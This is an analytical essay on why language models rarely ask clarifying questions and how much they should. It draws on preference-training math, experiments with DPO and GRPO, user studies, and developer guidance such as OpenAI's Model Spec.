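Preference or reward training can teach a model that seldom asks clarifying questions to ask about most ambiguous requests, and it could presumably do the reverse. Judges usually compare single responses, and a clarifying question helps only after the user replies, so ordinary preference data probably favours answering. But there is little direct evidence that this is why models seldom ask. Judges can also compare only the responses a model has produced, so if supervised fine-tuning has already made questions rare, preference training has few left to discourage.

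### Judging one response at a time

Suppose the request is "Write 03/04/2025 in words", and a judge has to choose between "4 March 2025" and "Does the month or the day come first?" If each user judges their own request and 70% meant March, 70% will choose the answer because it completes the task. Only the users who meant April have a reason to prefer the question. A hired judge who habitually reads the month first will find the question pointless and choose the answer every time.

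Preference training can turn a moderate preference like this into a nearly absolute one. In DPO, the loss on each comparison is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta$ is the log of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If the answer wins a share $w$ of its comparisons with the question, the average loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of asking by

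$$\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $w = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the factor is about 0.0002. A model that used to ask half the time would then ask about once in 5,000 responses, although 30% of users wanted the question. Training normally stops well short of this minimum, but it still pushes the model toward asking less often.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, and call it a conjecture. In their terms, preference training maximises the expected value of $U(\theta, q, a)$, where $U$ is the benefit to the user, $\theta$ is what the user wants, $q$ is the request and $a$ is a single response. But the user cares about the benefit of the whole conversation, including their own reply and how the model uses it. Herlihy and colleagues add that hired judges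 may guess $\theta$ wrongly, and may like long answers more than users do. That favours a response that covers every possibility over a short question.

They also simulated a user who wanted a film that met up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them, and had GPT-4 make recommendations. A recommendation's score was the share of requirements it met. A clarifying question scored zero in the first turn because it recommended nothing, so a judge who saw only that turn would have ranked it last. By the second turn, conversations that began with a question had done much better than those that began with a recommendation, especially when the user had mentioned at most one requirement.

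The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of asking. Each conversation ended as soon as GPT-4 recommended something, whereas a real user could reject the film and say why. The simulated user also answered every question. Herlihy and colleagues tested only the finished GPT-4, which usually answered vague requests directly, so they could not tell which stage of training had taught it to do this.

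### Questions in a preference dataset

Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.77% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback and 18.35% of the rejected ones. They conclude that the dataset explicitly signals that asking questions is dispreferred.

The 18.35% rate for rejected responses needs a check, because the paper also gives it as the rate for the whole dataset. If 13.77% of preferred responses and 18.35% of rejected responses contain a question, the rate over all responses should be about 16.1%. The share of pairs with a question in either response could be 18.35% only if every preferred response with a question was paired with a rejected response that also had one. The reported chi-squared statistic of 484 fits a comparison of the two rates in groups of about 62,000 each, which is close to the number of requests in UltraFeedback. So 18.35% is probably the rate for rejected responses,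 and the figure for the whole dataset is probably a mistake.

The difference is real but modest. If questions occurred independently in the two halves of each pair, about 11% of pairs would have a question only in the preferred response and 16% only in the rejected one. A response with a question would then lose 58% of its comparisons with a response that had none. (If questions tend to occur in both halves together, it would lose more often than that.)

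As with UltraChat, these counts include every kind of question, and clarifying questions may be a small minority. The judges may also not have penalized the questions. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of very different quality, and if the weaker ones asked more questions, their responses would lose for other reasons. After DPO on this dataset, Mistral asked follow-up questions in 16% of messages, down from 20%, but its clarifying questions did not become rarer. A count limited to clarifying questions, and to pairs in which the same model wrote both responses, would be much more informative.

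### Letting the judge see the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also suspect single-turn judging, and they say that this is speculation. They changed the procedure so that the judge replies to a clarifying question and sees the model's next response before choosing. Simulated users did the judging, on factual questions for which people had recorded several acceptable answers:

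1. GPT-4 wrote clarifying questions for two sets of 4,000 requests. In one set, human annotators had found several readings. In the other, a language model's own guesses at the answer had disagreed.
2. The researchers fine-tuned three base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, on these questions.
3. For each new request, the fine-tuned model wrote six candidate questions.
4. Simulated users, one for each recorded answer, replied to each candidate.
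5. A second model answered the request after each reply, and the candidate's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted.
6. DPO trained the model towards the higher-scoring candidates.

In the main comparison the models always ask, so the results show which training produces better questions, not which makes models more willing to ask. With double-turn preferences, the final answers had an F1 score of 32.8 for Llama 2, 36.5 for Llama 3 and 33.9 for Gemma. When Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, ranked the same candidates, the scores were 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5. This gap of roughly five points is the paper's main result. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, using Starling's rankings raised Llama 2's score by 2.4 points and changed the other two by less than one. Judging a single turn therefore seems to be a poor way to tell useful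 questions from useless ones, whether or not it also favors answers over questions.

The effect on how often models ask can be seen in a second version of the models, which could either ask or answer. The paper reports the model's average number of turns, and subtracting one gives its asking rate. The test set had 1,960 requests, 60% of them ambiguous.

| Base model | Asked after supervised fine-tuning | Asked after double-turn preferences |
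|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 57% |
| Gemma 7B | 43% | 61% |

So preferences can have a large effect on how often a model asks, at least when it has already learned to ask. The model here was first trained on 8,000 clarifying-question targets, and without them it might not have produced any questions for the simulated users to prefer.

How the preferences are combined also affects whether a clarifying question is rewarded. Zhang and colleagues scored each response by its average success across users and let a direct answer win ties. In the date example, a question would succeed with all users and "4 March" with 70% of them, so the question would win. A majority vote would favour "4 March", because the 70% who meant March would get the right date either way, and sooner without a question. Showing judges the second turn may therefore not be enough to reward questions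 if a developer keeps only the majority's choice.

Zhang and colleagues report a 3% improvement in deciding when to ask, measured by whether the model answers directly when the request is clear and its answer would be right. With their method, Llama 2 scored 61.9%, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two earlier methods and 55.4% for asking equally often but at random. It was only slightly better than random asking at matching people's judgments of which requests were ambiguous, scoring 53.7% compared with 52.1%.

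The model may have learned to ask when it needed help, whether or not the request was ambiguous. In the always-ask experiment, Llama 2 scored an F1 of 38.3 on requests with only one reading, compared with 25.4 for a model that answered directly. Those requests needed no clarification, but the simulated user knew the answer. The researchers removed replies that contained it word for word, but the remaining replies could still have given useful hints.

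These experiments show that better judging can make models ask more, but not that ordinary judging makes them ask less. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3 and Gemma asked clarifying questions on about 40% of requests. Zhang and colleagues could have used Starling to choose between those questions and the models' direct answers, but they used it only to rank questions against each other. If the first comparison had made the asking rate collapse, that would have been good evidence that single-turn preferences suppress questions.

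### A question has to be sampled before it can be rewarded

The two explanations meet here, because the model being trained usually writes the responses that get judged. Suppose supervised fine-tuning leaves a model asking about a certain kind of request with probability $p$. The probability that at least one of $n$ sampled responses contains a question is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If the model asks a question once in 1,000 responses, the probability of at least one question is 0.2% in a pair of responses, 0.8% in a group of eight, and 6.2% in a group of 64. In a group without a question, GRPO can only compare answers with other answers, so the group provides no training signal about asking, even if users would have strongly preferred a question.

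The same point holds for average rewards. If questions earn $R_{\text{ask}}$ on average and answers earn $R_{\text{ans}}$, the expected reward is $J = pR_{\text{ask}} + (1-p)R_{\text{ans}}$, and its slope with respect to the logit $z$ for asking is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{ask}} - R_{\text{ans}}).$$

The difference in reward determines whether asking becomes more or less common, and $p(1-p)$ determines how fast. That factor is 0.25 for a model that asks half the time and about 0.001 for one that asks once in 1,000 responses, so the same reward would act 250 times more slowly on the second model. (GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which makes up some of the difference when a question does appear.)

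Preference training can neither reward nor punish a question that the model never asks. If supervised fine-tuning has already brought the asking rate close to zero, judges who dislike questions can't be the reason it is low, though they may help to keep it there. If fine-tuning leaves the rate at 12% or 40%, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the judges' preferences could easily determine the final rate.

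Asking a question in only one of every 1,000 responses makes it harder for a model to learn to ask through reinforcement learning, but doesn't prevent it. A run with 500 steps, 64 requests per step and eight responses to each request samples 256,000 responses, of which about 256 would contain a question. If those questions reliably received higher rewards than answers, the model would probably learn to ask more. At a rate of one in a million, the run would most likely contain no questions.

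### From never asking to asking too much

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), reward took a model from asking no clarifying questions to asking about most ambiguous requests. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, the conversations about company accounts, 16% of which are ambiguous. They began with a short supervised stage on about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, then ran up to 300 steps of GRPO, with five responses per request and GPT-4o simulating the user.

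The reward had three parts. One was the F1 score of the final answer. Another, worth 0.3, went by labels that marked each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The third part, information gain, measured how useful the user's reply was. If $y^*$ is the right answer, it is

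$$\text{IG} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without reply}).$$

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. If a reply doubles the probability of the right answer, the information gain is 0.69, which adds about 0.21 to the reward after weighting. Li and colleagues trained versions with different parts of the reward removed:

| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | F1 of final answers |
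|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to choose between asking and answering | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| After the supervised stage | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Then reward for the final answer only | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Final answer and information gain | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Final answer and ambiguity labels | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| All three | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The second row is strange, since *Clarification Is Not Enough* found that supervised training on PACIFIC taught models to ask clarifying questions in roughly 70% of ambiguous turns. Perhaps few of the 1,300 conversations contained a clarifying question, or the loss covered only the final message in each. Either way, supervised training on targets that are mostly answers seems to have removed a habit of asking, though an indiscriminate one, which fits the imitation account well.

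The later rows show that such a habit needn't persist. The supervised model must still have asked questions occasionally when its responses were sampled during training. Li and colleagues note that information gain gives no signal when no response in the group contains a question. The label-based reward has the same limitation, because if all five responses fail to ask, each loses 0.3 and the comparison within the group cancels out the penalty.

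Most of the increase came from labels marking which requests deserved a question, a much more direct signal than a judge's preference for well-timed questions. The full reward also made the model ask too often. If 16% of requests are ambiguous, about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. Results vary between models, however. Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same recipe, asked questions on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. Each figure comes from a single training run.

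Rewarding a model for asking questions doesn't ensure that the questions are good. Li and colleagues trained a smaller, three-billion-parameter model with and without the information-gain reward, keeping the labels in both cases. Both versions learned to ask questions at about the same rate, but without the information-gain reward, the F1 score of answers given after a question fell to nearly zero.

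The quality of the user's replies matters too. When a weak model played the user, the trained 7B model asked clarifying questions on only 46% of ambiguous requests. The researchers checked eight cases by hand, and the weak model's reply matched the user's intended meaning in only one.

### Reward without a supervised first stage

Zhao and colleagues come closest to producing more questions by reward alone. Their benchmark of questions with missing details, AskBench, also has a training method, which applies GRPO directly to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, with eight sampled conversations per request. They describe no supervised stage before it. Another model acts as judge, with a list of the missing details, and gives these rewards:

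| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Still asks | −2.0 |

After training, the model obtained every missing detail before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%, and its share of correct final answers rose from 33% to 62%. Part of the gain in correct answers probably has nothing to do with asking, because accuracy also rose from 65% to 94% on complete questions from MedQA, one of the four sources of test questions. The gain in obtaining missing details is better evidence that training improved asking, although the judge that gave the rewards also scored the test.

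This result weakens any version of the imitation hypothesis in which a model must copy questions before it can ask them readily. It is less informative about models that almost never ask, because Qwen was not one of them. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen on IN3, a set of tasks for agents, where their published rates imply 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones. Before the reward training, Qwen asked about 11 of the 17 vague tasks, so there were already many questions to reinforce. Qwen's instruction data are private and may also have contained clarifying questions.

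After training, the model asked clarifying questions on 16 of the 17 vague tasks. It also asked them on three of the eight clear tasks, up from none before training. That increase is unsurprising, because every request it was trained on was missing something and any answer before the last turn lost 2 points, so the model had no chance to learn that some requests need no question.

A version trained by supervised fine-tuning on conversations of the same kind obtained every missing detail in 58% of cases, so imitation alone produced most of the improvement. But it asked needless questions in 11% of cases, against 3% for the reward-trained model. Its score on a test of health conversations also fell from 0.53 to 0.25, while the reward-trained model's rose to 0.61. Reward training may work better here because the model practises on its own responses instead of copying someone else's.

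Reward training adds less when it follows good supervised training. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 synthetic examples. Whether a request was labelled as needing clarification depended partly on whether five different models gave conflicting answers to it. After supervised training, the model decided correctly whether to ask in 79.6% of cases on one test and 62.0% on another. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised these figures to 81.9% and 65.2%. The reward measured agreement with the same synthetic labels, so it could refine what the model had already learned from them but provided little new information.

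### Rewards for correct answers

Whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers discourages questions depends mainly on whether anyone can reply. If the episode ends after one response, asking about the date earns nothing and answering "4 March" earns 0.7 on average, so training will push the model towards answering. If a user can reply, asking leads to the right date every time and earns 1, less any penalty for the extra turn, so the same reward can favour asking.

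Rewarding correct answers has had a weak effect on asking, even with a user present. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it raised the asking rate on ambiguous requests from zero to only 9%, while F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.68, mostly through better direct answers. In the shopping game, which had a small penalty for each question, GRPO made the model stop asking too early. A correct guess earns as much reward as a correct answer that follows a question, and guessing better may be easier to learn than asking.

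None of these experiments measured what happens when a model that asks at a moderate rate is trained for a long time on single-turn problems with checkable answers, which is the case that matters most for current models. Such problems are usually complete, so this training would rarely penalize questions about ambiguous requests directly. Any drop in asking would have to spread from clear problems to unclear ones through shared weights, as it could in supervised fine-tuning. If it spread mainly to similar requests, models would end up asking less about code than about personal advice. GPT-5 shows that pattern, but OpenAI has not published enough about its training to establish whether this is the cause.

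## How often should the right response be a question?

Whether a model asks too rarely depends on the requests it receives. A question is worth asking when knowing what the user meant would improve the result enough to justify the extra turn. Many ambiguous requests don't warrant a question, because a wrong guess does little harm or the user can easily correct it.

### When a question pays

In the date example, "4 March" is right for 70% of users, and asking first gets the date right for everyone. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let $c$ be the user's time and irritation from the extra turn, in the same units. Guessing is then worth 0.7 on average and asking is worth $1 - c$, so asking is better if $c$ is less than 0.3.

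More generally, suppose reading $i$ has probability $p_i$, and response $a$ is worth $u(a, i)$ to a user who meant reading $i$. The model should ask if

$$\sum_i p_i \max_a u(a, i) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i p_i\, u(a, i) \;>\; c.$$

The first sum is the average result when the intended reading is known and the model gives the best response to it. The second is the best average result the model can get by giving everybody the same response. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information. It is zero whenever the same response is best for every reading, no matter how ambiguous the wording is.

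A wrong answer can also do harm. If a wrong date does twice as much harm as the right date does good, the maximum burden at which a question is still worth asking rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a design guideline for AI products, uses the example of an assistant that makes phone calls and isn't sure which of two Bills the user wants. If calling the wrong Bill is five times as bad as having to answer a question, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 80% sure.

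If one user in ten leaves rather than reply, asking about the date is worth only about $0.9 - c$, and the limit on $c$ falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. Even if every user replies, a model that puts 95% on March when the true figure is 70% will ask only if $c$ is below 0.05, so it will guess too often despite following the rule correctly.

### Guessing openly, or answering twice

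So far the alternative to asking has been a guess that the user can't correct. A model can also state its assumption, as in "4 March 2025, reading the month first". Only the 30% of users who meant April then need a second turn to correct it, whereas everyone needs one if the model asks. If a correction takes effort $r$ and answering a question takes effort $c$, stating the assumption takes $0.3r$ on average. Asking is better only if a correction takes more than about three times as much effort as answering a question.

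This works only if the user notices the mistake. "4 March 2025" shows how the model read the digits, even without a note. But a user who knows no Spanish can't tell that "Estás invitado" is addressed to one man the user knows well, so the model would have to add that in English.

A model can avoid a second turn by answering every reading of the request. For example, "4 March 2025, or 3 April if the day comes first" covers both readings of a date. But each missing detail multiplies the number of answers. The invitation lacks three details, so it has eight possible forms in the Spanish of Spain. A user can cope with a list of eight short sentences, but eight versions of a long document would be too many.

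The table compares the four responses for the date and for a ten-page report, using invented penalties and a best guess that is right 70% of the time in both cases. For the date, the penalty is 0.1 for any extra turn and 0.02 for reading a second date. For the report, the penalty for answering a question is only 0.02 because the result is worth so much more, but it is 0.5 for waiting for a rewrite and 0.4 for sorting through two complete reports.

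| Response | Date in words | Ten-page report |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently, with mistakes unnoticed | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Guess and state the assumption | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Answer both readings | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Ask first | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The two requests are equally ambiguous, but a question is the best response to only one of them. For the date, guessing without saying so is the worst choice, and asking is the second worst.

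### What people do when an instruction is unclear

The human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified in 2% of their turns, but that figure doesn't show which requests they didn't question. The Minecraft dialogues that Madge and colleagues used to test models are more revealing, because the original builders were people. The researchers merged two earlier sets of annotations for 100 dialogues, one marking ambiguous references and the other marking clarification questions, to see whether the questions coincided with the ambiguities.

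They hardly ever did. The dialogues contained 40 references of the kinds studied that could point to more than one thing, and only one of these was even near the subject of a later clarification question. People did ask, though. There were 182 clarification questions, and 77% of the dialogues had at least one. (Madge and colleagues give this as 3.1% of utterances, but 182 of the 3,343 utterances they list would be 5.4%.)

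Most of the questions were about the task. One builder, told to place two orange blocks to the right of another, asked how to orient them. Others asked which colour to use, or whether to repeat a pattern on the other side. By contrast, many of the ambiguous references were in remarks like "that's perfect", where the builder's best response is the same whatever "that" refers to.

Builders also often acted first and then asked "like that?" This resembles stating an assumption, and it makes sense in a game where removing a block takes only a moment. But sometimes it led to more work. One builder guessed wrong about what "the previous one" meant and had to redo the work, and another misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to make extensive changes. So what people do is not a perfect standard for what a model should do.

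Madge and colleagues report the opposite pattern in models, which asked more than people did about ambiguous references and less about uncertainty over the task. The evidence is thin. The finding about references rests on a handful of questions about 16 phrases, as judged by one person. The published counts don't separate the models' questions about the task from their other questions, and in the sample dialogues the models asked about colour and orientation much as people did. If the difference is real, the models were responding to unclear wording, while people were asking for what they needed to continue.

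### What users gain from being asked

Even a well-chosen question may help the user less than the rule assumes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 180 people recruited online. Half used an assistant that asked clarifying questions, and half used one that didn't. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York.

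Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. In one part, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week, and might prefer to install it themselves or to have someone do it. The assistant in the questioning group asked about two of the three preferences and followed the replies, and it picked the third at random. The researchers had prepared all the responses in advance, at about 200 words each. Each participant saw three responses, two of which contained a planted mistake that broke a requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

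| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Found the response useful (out of 7) | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Asked for a change because of a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Time spent reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
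| Accepted a flawed response unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt better understood ($p = .020$) and were more satisfied ($p = .043$), but the difference in usefulness could easily be chance ($p = .15$). There may still have been a gain in usefulness. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published spreads, runs from about −0.1 to 0.5 points, and 0.5 would be as large as the gain in feeling understood.

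Still, the questions did improve the fit, so a bigger gain would have been no surprise. Responses in the questioning group matched two and a half of the three preferences on average, compared with one and a half with random choices. The effect was probably small because people lost little by getting the other option. Zheng and colleagues wrote each option with a benefit and a drawback, and neither was better overall. Even when users split evenly between two readings, a question has little value if they would be nearly as happy with either answer. The participants also didn't have to live with their choices, which would have made a mismatch matter more.

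Participants said that answering the questions took little effort, but people in the questioning group also reviewed responses more quickly and accepted more of the flawed ones. If one response in ten had such a flaw, a rise of 13 percentage points in the acceptance of flawed responses would mean about 1.3 more of them accepted per 100 responses. That hardly matters for a dinner with friends, but it might outweigh the benefit of asking when the task involves a lease.

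Missed mistakes probably don't explain all of this extra acceptance, since people who weren't asked questions had more mismatches with their preferences to object to. They pointed out the planted mistake in 38% of flawed responses, compared with 30% in the questioning group, a difference that could be chance ($p = .14$). The evidence is stronger within the questioning group, where people pointed out 37% of the mistakes in parts the assistant hadn't asked about but only 23% of those in parts it had ($p = .019$). They may have felt that the parts they had been asked about were settled, or looked less closely because the text reflected their own choice. The design can't separate these explanations.

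### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, states the decision rule in words. The model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. Before asking, it should try to fill the gap from the conversation, the user's files or the web. If the gap remains, it should usually attempt the task and mention what information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear to attempt.

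OpenAI gives sample requests with good and bad responses:

| Request | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless the model already knows which one the user follows |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about tone and memories |
| The purpose of a pill, from a blurry photograph | Ask for the name on the label |
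| Python code to translate, with only JavaScript as output | Translate, and state the assumed environment in a code comment |

Most of these follow from the rule. A wrong guess about a pill could be dangerous, and a generic card would be of little use. The request for code says to output nothing else, so a question might go straight into a program that can't reply.

OpenAI's judgment on the Giants example is harder to justify. An answer that names the San Francisco Giants makes its assumption just as clear as one that names Rochester, New York, so a football fan could correct it in one turn. Yet OpenAI counts that answer as a violation when the model knows nothing about the user, whereas for Rochester it counts the question as the violation. OpenAI may consider the readings of "Giants" more evenly balanced, or think that the wrong roster annoys people more than a question does.

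When a model carries out a long task for a user, both a wrong guess and a wait for an answer can waste more time. Suppose an agent has eight hours of work ahead and is 90% sure what the user wants. Guessing wastes 48 minutes on average, so a question that takes a minute to answer is worth asking at the start. If the user has gone home for twelve hours, waiting would waste more time than guessing, so guessing is better unless a mistake would be impossible to undo.

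OpenAI therefore puts most of the asking at the beginning. The model and user should agree on a scope that covers the goals, the acceptable costs and side effects, and when the model must stop for clarification. In the sample response to a request to book a trip to London, the assistant lists half a dozen assumptions, including the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks for corrections to all of them at once before it books anything. Within the scope, the model may make reasonable assumptions if they would be acceptable under every plausible reading, but it needs approval to go beyond the scope. OpenAI also warns that too many requests for confirmation could train users to approve everything automatically.

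The model can also make a wrong guess less harmful. In another example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. If the user can recover the emails, the assistant has less reason to ask which ones to remove.

OpenAI published this edition in October 2025 and has revised it since. The summary of an August revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes to the guidance on teenagers and on requests with false premises. It lists none on clarifying questions, but it also mentions some small changes without specifying them. The guidance describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow it yet.

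Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) serves a similar purpose for the Claude models. Anthropic writes in its summary of the helpfulness section that it wants Claude to speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Claude can respect users' ability to decide either by asking what they want or by giving an answer and stating its assumptions, so it has to judge which suits the particular request.

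### The right share for a dataset

If the targets in an instruction dataset followed the decision rule, the share that were clarifying questions would be

$$s^* = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[G_k > c_k].$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$, $G_k$ is the expected gain from knowing what the user meant, and $c_k$ is the loss from asking. $G_k$ should be measured against the best response that asks nothing, which may be a guess with its assumption stated. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result varies greatly with the requests. In the table, the 5% is close to the share of InstructGPT's fine-tuning prompts that contractors tagged as ambiguous, and the other inputs are made up.

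| Requests in the dataset | Ambiguous | Of those, worth a question | Right share of question targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mathematics problems | 0% | – | 0% |
| General chat | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Long office tasks | 40% | 50% | 20% |

A dataset in which 1% of target responses are clarifying questions could therefore have exactly enough of them or a twentieth of what it needs. The human rate of 2% in MultiWOZ wouldn't be a suitable goal for any of the three.

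Not every ambiguous request should get a question, either. Under OpenAI's guidance, the right target for the Rochester request is an answer that states its assumption. Anyone auditing a dataset by hand would need to separate such answers from those that guess without saying so, because a dataset could have very few clarifying questions and still handle ambiguity well. If the targets are mostly unstated guesses, some should be replaced with questions, but others only need a sentence stating the assumption.

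Raising the share of questions to a fixed quota could do harm. If most requests are clear, a developer can meet the quota only by attaching questions to requests that don't need them, and some fine-tuned models already ask needlessly. Demonstrators also need to agree on the penalty for asking a question. If half of them set it at 0.2 and half at 0.4, they will split evenly on the date request, and a model that copies them will ask at random half the time. Examples like OpenAI's would help them agree on when to ask.

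A training record also has to show the circumstances that determine whether the model should ask. The right response to "Delete the old drafts" may be a question when the user is present, and a reversible step, such as moving the files to an archive, when the agent is working overnight. If the prompt in both records contains only the request, the model will learn a mix of the two responses without learning when each is right. It could learn the difference if a system message showed whether anyone was available to reply.
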